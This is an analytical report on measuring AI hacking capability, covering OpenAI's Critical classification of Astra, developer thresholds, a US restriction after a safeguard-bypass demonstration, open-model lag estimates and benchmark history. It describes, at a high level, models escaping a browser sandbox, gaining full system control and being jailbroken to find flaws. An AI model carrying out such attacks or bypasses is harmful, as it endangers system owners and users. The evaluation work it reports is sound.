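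By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data had included some of these vulnerabilities, so it built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

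Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, escaping the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

A single well-documented success can be enough to show that a model has reached a capability threshold, even without a trend. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the sandbox escape would be just as worrying without that comparison. The evidence could come from a security company's demonstration as well as from a developer or a government, provided that the tester records how much people helped.

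OpenAI's published evidence doesn't fully match its own definition. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments covered only one browser and one operating system. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, and the announcement doesn't specify how much the experts guided Astra. Irregular found that Astra could run commands on a server through a flaw in a widely used database and alter text messages on an up-to-date phone. But the browser Astra attacked had its sandbox switched off, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's Zero Energy result in December fits the other route to Critical better because the models had only a goal, though a fault in the range made their task easier.

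Classifying Astra as Critical was reasonable, but it required judgement about what "many" and "hardened" mean. The classification also meant that OpenAI's policy required safeguards even for use inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and introduced monitoring that alerts staff, who can stop the model's work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September, with the most advanced hacking abilities initially reserved for a small group of testers.

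OpenAI treated one model as High in February and classified another as Critical in September, but the seven months between those decisions don't measure how quickly AI hacking ability improved. Nobody has defined how far apart the two levels are, and the February decision was a precaution, so the first model may not have reached High.

### What other developers' thresholds compare

Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. The table summarizes some of them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they used.

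| Developer | Threshold | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm without the model |
| Amazon | The model lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Publicly available research and tools |
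| Magic | The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure | Cost without the model |
| Meta | The model can find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more | Human working time |

OpenAI's thresholds and Anthropic's wording depend mostly on what a model can do, while Amazon's threshold depends on how much it adds to the hacking ability already available. A new model that was only as good at hacking as a free one could still be Critical by OpenAI's definition, but it would not cross Amazon's threshold.

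Google DeepMind's wording is closest to what governments care about because it refers to harm. It is also the hardest to test, since a hacking score doesn't measure harm and "severe" has no numerical definition. Meta's threshold is the easiest to connect to a time horizon because it uses expert time, although a month of searching for flaws in well-protected software may be harder for a model than a month of other hacking work.

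Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when models are approaching them. If developers define a threshold only in words, they can't predict when a model will cross it, even with an accurate trend.

### A restriction that followed one demonstration

In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic understood the government to have acted because of a demonstration in which someone got past the safeguards and had a model look for software flaws.

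Anthropic objected that the flaws "all appear relatively simple" and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing safeguards. Riegler and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about measurement, because there was no shared way to express how much the demonstration added to existing ability.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the claim could be tested without measuring a trend. A tester could have compared the models on one date by giving the same code to several public models, with the same scaffold and token budget. If the restricted model found ten flaws, its gain would be small if the best public model found nine and large if that model found only two. The demonstration alone is consistent with either result.

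Anyone who can get past a model's safeguards may also be able to use it for harder attacks that public models can't manage. A comparison on simple flaws would not have measured that gain. To measure it, the tester would have to add difficult tasks to the ones in the original demonstration.

The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". It attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. The researchers tested how hard the safeguards were to get past. That is relevant to the release decision but doesn't show what an attacker who succeeded would gain, so the original dispute remained unresolved.

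Anthropic later drafted a scale for this purpose with its partners. The scale rates each method of bypassing safeguards from 0 to 4, based on how much ability the method adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. A method scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. This would have let others check Anthropic's objection, but the scale is still an early draft from a company with a stake in the scores.

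An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows why simply counting successful attempts to get past safeguards can mislead. They made 225 attempts on each of two older models, with tasks that included hacking. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often mistaken well-organised refusals for compliance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61% and the researcher's was 46%. Only one person read the responses, and only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But two automated graders using published criteria also found a large difference between the models, rating 43% to 44% of GPT-4o's responses as harmful and 5% to 12% of Sonnet 4's.

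Testers can also study how much a model helps the people who use it. When RAND gave people chatbots to help with its hacking challenges, it found no statistically significant benefit. Claude Code, a coding agent, later solved all the challenges, taking under an hour for each and costing less than $20 in total. After that, a new model that could solve these challenges would have added little to what the public already had. A decision to restrict a model can therefore become outdated even if the original measurement was accurate.

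Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act and, if necessary, restrict their availability. Riegler and colleagues point out that the act's list of responsible parties, which includes providers, deployers, distributors and importers, does not clearly cover someone who builds a powerful scaffold around another company's model. They would make whoever controls the complete system responsible for assessing it. This would fill a gap, because a regulator who tests only the model could miss abilities the scaffold adds, but the rule would be hard to enforce against an anonymous programmer who publishes a scaffold for free.

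### How long before open models catch up?

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after people have downloaded it, monitor how they use it or stop them from removing the safeguards. Restricting a dangerous closed model achieves much less once an open model matches it, so the lag between the two gives defenders time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated this lag at four to seven months. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates. AISI could express the lag in months only because it had repeated the measurement on closed models from different dates. Testing GLM-5.2 alone would have produced a score but no estimate of the lag. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could include older models in the comparison.

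| Open model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Closest closed model on the corporate network range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5: just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5: 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

On the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline estimate of four to seven months. That estimate is thus the lag of the best open model, which is more useful to defenders because an attacker can choose which model to download.

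AISI found the same matches on the narrow tasks when it used all 96 and raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task. But it made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both solved every time. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could make about 2.5 times as many attempts with GLM-5.2, so the lag at equal cost is probably shorter than the lag at equal tokens.

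The NCSC's forecast that open models will match Astra during 2027 rests on AISI's work, so it isn't independent support for AISI's estimate of the lag. In the passage that Help Net Security quotes, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cites "AISI reporting" for a lag of four to six months and derives the forecast from it. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months. It's unclear why the two ranges differ, but Haigh may have had a newer figure.

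Adding the lag to Astra's release date suggests that an open model would match Astra in the first few months of 2027. Haigh's forecast allows the whole year, and open models may need the extra time. AISI cautioned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If later closed models have kept that lead and open models have continued at their old pace, the lag is now 11 to 14 months, and an open model would match Astra between August and November 2027, still within Haigh's forecast. If closed models are instead 17 months ahead of the trend, as AISI's longest tasks suggested, open models wouldn't catch up until the middle of 2028.

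A test of another open model that summer doesn't settle the question. CAISI (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the most recent leading models in a preliminary joint test with AISI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this fits the four-to-seven-month pattern. It does fit, because a model with that lag in July would match closed models from before the April jump and fall well short of the latest ones. But a model that was a year behind would also fall well short of the latest ones. To distinguish between these lags, testers have to find which older closed model Kimi K3 matches.

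AISI could check the NCSC's forecast by running each leading open model on the version of Zero Energy that Astra solved. It would have to keep a copy of that version, because it plans to change the range.

Much of the NCSC's advice doesn't depend on when open models catch up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take unnecessary systems off the internet, and that he acknowledged none of this was new. The date matters more for slow work, such as replacing old systems that can't receive security updates. If a replacement takes nine months, an organisation that starts in December 2026 will finish in September 2027. That is months too late if open models catch up in the spring, but possibly in time if they catch up in the autumn. If they catch up in the spring, the organisation would have to take the old system offline until the replacement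 is ready.

### From test scores to risk

Governments want to know how much damage a model might cause, which a test score alone doesn't measure. Jackson and colleagues propose connecting scores to damage with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, such as a model's ability, attackers' skill and companies' defences, with probabilities for how each affects the others. A new test result changes the estimate of the model's ability, which in turn changes the estimate of damage.

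A small invented example shows the calculation. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into well-defended companies. The model then completes a cyber range. A model with the ability would complete the range 90% of the time. The range has no active defenders, so a model without the ability would also complete it 20% of the time. The chance that the new model has the ability is now:

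(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

Suppose an attempted attack causes severe damage 10% of the time if the model has the ability and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The test result raises the estimated risk per attack from 3.7% to 6.9%, so a government that had set its threshold at 5% would act.

The calculation shows which assumptions matter. If models without the ability complete the range 60% of the time instead of 20%, the chance that the new model has the ability is only 39%. The estimated risk is then 4.5%, and the government wouldn't act. The network lets people see and criticize the assumed completion rate for models without the ability, but that rate is still a guess. Measuring it would require knowing which models can break into well-defended companies, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

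Jackson and colleagues present the method as a practical way to build thresholds, without proposing a definitive one, and illustrate it with AI-assisted phishing. It may work less well for attacks on hardened networks, where analysts would have few past cases involving AI from which to estimate the probabilities. It would still improve on current thresholds if developers published their assumptions and updated them after each test.

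RAND also notes that tests of attacks leave out what AI does for defenders. Suppose the new model in the example also helps companies find and fix their flaws, and this halves the damage rate whether or not the model can break in. The estimated risk after the test is then about 3.5% instead of 6.9%, below the government's 5% threshold, even though the model's score on the range is the same.

This is a strong objection to treating a hacking score as a measure of risk. It matters much less for a threshold such as Critical, which OpenAI defines by what a model can do. For a release decision, it makes it important to consider who gets access. OpenAI planned to let defenders use Astra's advanced abilities after the first group of testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This could give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model.

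Defenders benefit only if they act on what the model finds. After a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can still exploit it at organisations that haven't installed the update. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

RAND recommends tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. These tests would be more realistic, but they cost more to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are. They would also make a trend harder to interpret, because the success rate could stay the same if attackers and defenders both improve between two tests. Testers could separate the attackers' improvement from the defenders' by running each new attacking model against last year's defenders as well as this year's.

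## Was testing the same tasks over time a distinct contribution of safety-motivated evaluators?

Peters, AISI and Lyptus all published doubling times for AI hacking. XBOW and Irregular had also given the same tasks to successive models, but neither company published a rate of improvement. This difference is the main support for the claim that safety-motivated evaluators made a distinct contribution.

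However, the evaluators didn't do all five kinds of work that a useful trend requires: building fixed tasks, recording how hard testers tried to draw out the models' ability, finding out how long the tasks take people, setting thresholds in advance, and publishing a rate of change.

A team at Stanford University had done the first three by August 2024. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) rated the difficulty of 40 contest challenges by how long the fastest human team had taken. Eight models had one attempt at each challenge, with at most 15 rounds and a token limit per round. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the challenges. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

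For each model, Zhang and colleagues listed the longest human time among the challenges it had solved, which was always 9 or 11 minutes. This measure was a crude forerunner of the time horizon, published months before METR's method. But all eight models dated from 2024, too short a period to show a trend.

| Part | Safety-motivated evaluators | Other groups | What the other groups wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
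| Fixed tasks | AISI's private challenges (by 2024) | InterCode-CTF (2023); Cybench, NYU CTF and XBOW's 104 challenges (2024); OpenAI's private challenges (by 2024) | Research; proof for XBOW's buyers; OpenAI's own risk assessments |
| Recorded elicitation | AISI's constant token cap and its tests at several budgets (by 2026) | Cybench's limits, attempts and scaffolds (2024); XBOW's 80-action limit (by 2025) | Research; choosing a model for XBOW's product |
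| Human time | Peters (2025); Lyptus and AISI (by 2026) | Average for InterCode-CTF (2023); fastest team for each Cybench challenge (2024) | Rating the difficulty of tasks |
| Thresholds set in advance | Evidence for other people's decisions | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Magic and Meta (by January 2026) | Deciding when a model needs safeguards |
| Published rate of change | Peters and AISI (2025); Lyptus (2026) | Series of scores without a rate from XBOW and Irregular (2025) | Advertising a product; showing that models had improved |

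The table gives the dates by which the work was public or is known to have existed. Developers and security companies may have done some of it earlier in private.

### What a security company gains from a result

XBOW's customers pay for a system that finds flaws in their websites. They have little reason to care how much of its success comes from the model rather than XBOW's software, so XBOW has little reason to hold one constant while it improves the other.

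Companies also have little reason to publish low scores, whereas academic researchers routinely do so. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on real software containing 40 flaws for which the owners had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. When the agents had to find a flaw without being told what to look for, two failed every task, despite having up to three attempts at each.

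Low scores are essential for showing a trend. Suppose a product solves 2%, 10%, 40% and 80% of the same tasks at six-month intervals. If its maker starts publishing results only once the product can solve most of the tasks, outsiders see only the 80%. They can't tell whether the product took 18 months or five years to reach that score.

Cost is a weak excuse for not repeating tests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, put the cost of running a leading model without extended reasoning on all 1,507 of their tasks at about $3,000. A company with XBOW's funding could afford that for every important new model. But it would need a reason to keep testing old models too, and to show its competitors the results.

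Security companies have a good reason to compare models, because they have to choose which one to put in their product. XBOW tested models for this purpose and published some disappointing results. But a company choosing between current models doesn't need to know how they compare with one it stopped using two years ago, and it doesn't need to publish the scores.

This argument about incentives doesn't fit Irregular, which sells tests of models rather than a hacking product. Its customers want to know what a model can and can't yet do, so its incentives are much closer to AISI's than to XBOW's, although it depends on developers for business.

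### Benchmarks from universities and Meta

CyberGym is the best evidence that researchers outside the safety organisations could do much of this work. In its main test, a model receives the code of a real program and a short description of a known flaw. It has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed version. Ordinary software can therefore check the result. The flaws come from 188 open-source projects.

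Wang and colleagues ran 11 models in the same scaffold with a limit of 100 rounds, and the scores ranged from 0.1% to 17.9%. They also measured the effects of elicitation. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning. GPT-4.1's score varied much less across four scaffolds, from 7.2% to 9.4%.

They also made a serious attempt to check whether models might have seen the answers in training, which could distort any trend. For four models, they compared success on flaws disclosed before and after the model's training data ended. None of the differences was statistically significant. The check was weak for GPT-4.1, whose success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, because only 142 of the flaws were disclosed after its training data ended.

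CyberGym doesn't include how long each task takes a person, so a tester can't derive a time horizon from it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts needed about five hours on average to reproduce a reported flaw, but a tester can't tell from a single average which tasks take longer.

Meta, a developer with its own models to sell, published a set of security tests called CyberSecEval. The Cybench paper by Zhang and colleagues cites a 2024 version as a test of whether models can exploit flaws in short pieces of code. In 2025 Meta also released AutoPatchBench, which tests whether models can repair flaws found by fuzzing. Meta evidently didn't need pressure from an outside evaluator to publish tests that others could repeat.

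Universities, Meta and XBOW were also more open with their tasks than AISI was. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody else could run the challenges AISI and OpenAI had used, because neither had released them.

### Who paid for the benchmarks?

The academic benchmarks are weaker evidence against a distinct safety contribution than they first appear. Both Stanford papers name Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, a funder that lists potential risks from advanced AI among its focus areas.

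In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents on difficult, realistic tasks. It wanted benchmarks that people could use "to extrapolate whether and when" agents would be able to do things like steal or destroy billions of dollars in economic value. It asked for some tasks that would take an expert several hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved. To that end, it suggested giving partial credit and including tasks that take humans varying amounts of time.

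At least six of the resulting grants, worth about $8.2 million in total, were for tests of hacking or cybersecurity. The largest was Open Philanthropy's $2.94 million for work at Stanford led by Percy Liang, a co-author of both Stanford papers. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2.08 million, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1.72 million for the University of Maryland. A group called Straumli received $400,000 from Open Philanthropy.

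The other two grants supported Daniel Kang, who works on tests of hacking by AI agents. Open Philanthropy recommended $800,000 for his project at the University of Illinois, and Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* lists a further $265,000 in April 2025. Kang co-wrote CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used when it decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The grant descriptions describe this kind of test but don't name CVE-Bench, so they don't prove that the grants paid for it.

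Cybench closely matches the call for proposals. Its challenges span a wide range of difficulty, measured by how long humans took to solve them, and it divides them into smaller steps for which a model can earn partial credit. But Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the Stanford award to July 2024, only a month before the paper appeared, so the team must have done much of the work by then. The call could still have influenced the design, or Open Philanthropy could have chosen a project that already had the features it wanted.

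CyberGym is a better test of what would have happened without this money. It acknowledges partial support from the US National Science Foundation, which funds research of all kinds, and doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. The two groups weren't completely separate, though. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is an author of both CyberGym and BountyBench, and CyberGym used Cybench's agent as one of its four scaffolds.

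Open Philanthropy's grants support the claim that people worried about AI risk helped to produce repeatable tests. But Cybench is still a counterexample to the original claim that evaluators such as AISI and METR were the ones who produced them, because Open Philanthropy doesn't test models and the Stanford researchers weren't working for a safety-motivated evaluator.

Open Philanthropy also considered whether better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, since developers can use them as targets, but decided the benefits were larger. Zhang and colleagues made a similar judgement when they released Cybench's code, though they acknowledged that it might help others build stronger hacking agents.

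### Had the security industry already been doing this?

Security companies had taken part in repeated outside tests for years before AI agents could hack much. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which test products designed to detect intruders. Its staff imitate a known group of hackers in a test network and record which steps of the attack each product detects. CyCraft, one of the companies that took part, says in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* that the first evaluations took place in 2018.

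MITRE says it launched the programme partly because testing methods varied so much that results were hard to compare. In each round, all the companies face the same simulated attack, so a buyer can compare their products.

Comparing one year with another is much harder.

| Year | Companies taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
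| 2024 | 19 | Two-thirds of the companies below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

These figures come from Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025), which warns that the years are not directly comparable because MITRE imitates different attackers each time. Read as a trend, the figures would mean that security products stayed the same for a year, got much worse, and then became nearly perfect.

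In the third round, MITRE also dropped parts of the second that had involved a lot of human intervention. In 2024, it added harmless background activity to see which products would raise false alarms. For 2025, it built a larger network and extended the test to cloud services, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

The participants also changed. Some of the rise in 2025 came from weaker companies leaving, but this can't explain all of it. If two-thirds of the 19 companies in 2024 scored below 50%, only about six scored 50% or higher. Eleven took part in 2025, so at least five of them had either scored below 50% the year before or not taken part. Strong companies left too, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne.

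The companies also adapted to the test. Techzine reports that in 2024 some of them set their products to raise alerts for all kinds of background activity. This helped them catch the imitation attack, but a real security team using those settings would be overwhelmed by false alarms. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a day set aside for companies to change their settings and try again.

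MITRE doesn't rank the products, and one of its engineers, Lex Crumpton, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that the exercise was less about grades than about improving defences. The companies still advertise their results as grades. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft each reported 100% by counting the results differently.

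MITRE's programme shows that the security industry could organise neutral, repeated and public tests without prompting from people worried about AI, but not that the industry would have measured a trend. MITRE changed the attack every year, which suited its purpose but prevented comparison over time. It could have included the same old attack in every round, but companies would soon have tuned their products to catch it, and buyers mostly want to know how a product will cope with current attackers.

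The programme also shows how a voluntary test can lose its participants. Bengio and colleagues say that most efforts to manage AI risk are also voluntary. An AI developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could stop giving it early access to models. The evaluator could still test the public versions, but governments would get the results later, and the safeguards on those versions might hide some of the models' ability.

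### Who supplies whom?

Organisations in this field use so much of each other's work that it is difficult to credit any one of them with a result. SpecterOps, a commercial company that helped AISI build its ranges, also breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. It bases its ranges on attacks that worked on real clients. It sells dozens of ready-made scenarios to governments and AI companies, and offers to compare models' completion rates with those of humans. AISI's results on multi-step attacks therefore rest partly on knowledge that SpecterOps gained through its ordinary business.

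CyberGym's tasks involved even more groups. Google's fuzzing service found the flaws, and a project called ARVO packaged many of them for researchers to reproduce. About nine in ten of CyberGym's tasks come from ARVO. Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW co-authored ARVO and also helped to create NYU CTF. Anthropic and the developers of the Kimi and GLM models have since used CyberGym in reports on their own models.

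Cybench has a similar history. Its challenges came from contests run by organisations that included Hack The Box, a security-training company. Zhang and colleagues report in their BountyBench paper that AISI and its American counterpart used Cybench to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release. It was the only open-source hacking benchmark in that test. Anthropic later used it to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

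Irregular's private tasks appear in OpenAI's reports, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Irregular and Gray Swan under "third party assurance". Developers pay for these tests at least partly because they have promised to assess risk before releasing a model. So some of the demand for commercial testing comes from safety policies, even when no safety-motivated evaluator takes part.

### What would have happened without them?

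To judge the evaluators' contribution, we have to guess what would have happened without them, and the evidence is better for some parts of their contribution than for others. Being first may matter little if another group would have published the same result a month later. A group can also make a large difference without being first, for example by persuading everyone else to use the same test.

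Public tests with fixed tasks would almost certainly have appeared at about the same time without safety-motivated evaluators. InterCode-CTF came out in 2023, before Open Philanthropy's grants could have had much effect, and XBOW commissioned its challenges to impress buyers. But the public tests might have been easier or less reliable. InterCode-CTF's challenges took its authors an average of only 3.5 minutes to solve.

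NYU CTF would have been the obvious substitute for Cybench. Zhang and colleagues compared one of its hardest challenges to a Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest team 45 minutes. Without hints, no model could then solve a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, so NYU CTF would have left room for improvement at first. But most of its challenges were older than the models' training data. In its creators' tests, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored nothing in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Memorised answers would have inflated early models' scores and made later progress look slower than it was.

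Without Open Philanthropy's backing, a harder public set of tasks might not have appeared until CyberGym. CyberGym includes flaws disclosed as late as April 2025, so it can't have been complete until at least eight months after Cybench appeared. Another group might have filled the gap sooner if Cybench hadn't existed, so eight months is a rough estimate of the delay rather than a minimum.

**Recorded elicitation**, at least in its basic form, would also have appeared in public without the safety-motivated evaluators. Academic researchers normally describe their settings, and both Cybench and CyberGym compared several scaffolds. It is less certain that tests with very large budgets would have appeared. CyberGym limited its scaffold comparison to about $2 per task on average, whereas AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt on a cyber range. Developers could easily pay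 for such tests, but they might not have published the results. Irregular could have done its budget study without AISI, but it is less clear that it would have. The effect of large budgets would probably still have become public later, though how much later is unknown.

Anyone could get rough human times for hacking tasks, because hacking contests record how quickly teams solve their challenges. Zhang and colleagues didn't need METR's example to use them. Paying professionals to attempt the tasks is slower and more expensive, and companies had much less reason to do it. XBOW could advertise that its system had matched a top tester without knowing how long each challenge takes an ordinary tester. SpecterOps' offer suggests that AI companies might eventually have bought comparisons with people, but the results would have belonged to the buyers. Timing experts carefully and publishing the results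 was therefore one of the evaluators' more distinctive contributions.

Evaluators have a weaker claim to credit for thresholds, because the published ones for hacking come from developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy was citing Anthropic's policy as an example for its applicants. That policy proposed testing whether a model could survive and gather resources on its own, using tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A developer had therefore linked a safety level to human working time before METR published its time horizons.

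These thresholds came from concern about risk, even though the companies that wrote them sell AI. It is hard to tell how much outside evaluators influenced the thresholds. Without AISI and similar bodies, developers would probably still have written them, but would have faced fewer independent tests of whether their models had crossed them.

The evaluators' strongest claim to a distinct contribution is that they published a rate of change. Peters calculated a doubling time in 2025, and AISI published its own in December. This work required someone who wanted to know how fast models were improving and had nothing to sell, but it didn't require a large institution, since Peters worked alone and at his own expense.

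Someone else could have worked out a rate soon afterwards. Irregular's article from late 2025 gave Cybench scores of 10% for early 2024 and 82% for November 2025. The odds of success therefore rose 41-fold, from 0.11 to 4.6, which is 5.4 doublings in about 20 months, or roughly one every four months. This rate is much cruder than AISI's estimate because it tracks the odds of success rather than the length of tasks, and the scores came from different scaffolds. But a government would still have learned from it that models were improving quickly.

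On that evidence, a crude public rate might have been published less than a year later without Peters, AISI or Lyptus. But even the calculation from Irregular's figures uses Cybench, which a safety-motivated funder supported. It also requires the low score at the start, which Zhang and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus. A company selling a hacking product would have had little reason to publish that score.

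A better estimate, with human completion times and constant budgets, would probably have taken longer to appear. XBOW had the data to calculate one from its frozen applications, but didn't publish the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 together until April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could run all their old models on the same tasks at any time, so they may well have had private estimates. Governments would have had to rely on the developers to share those estimates.
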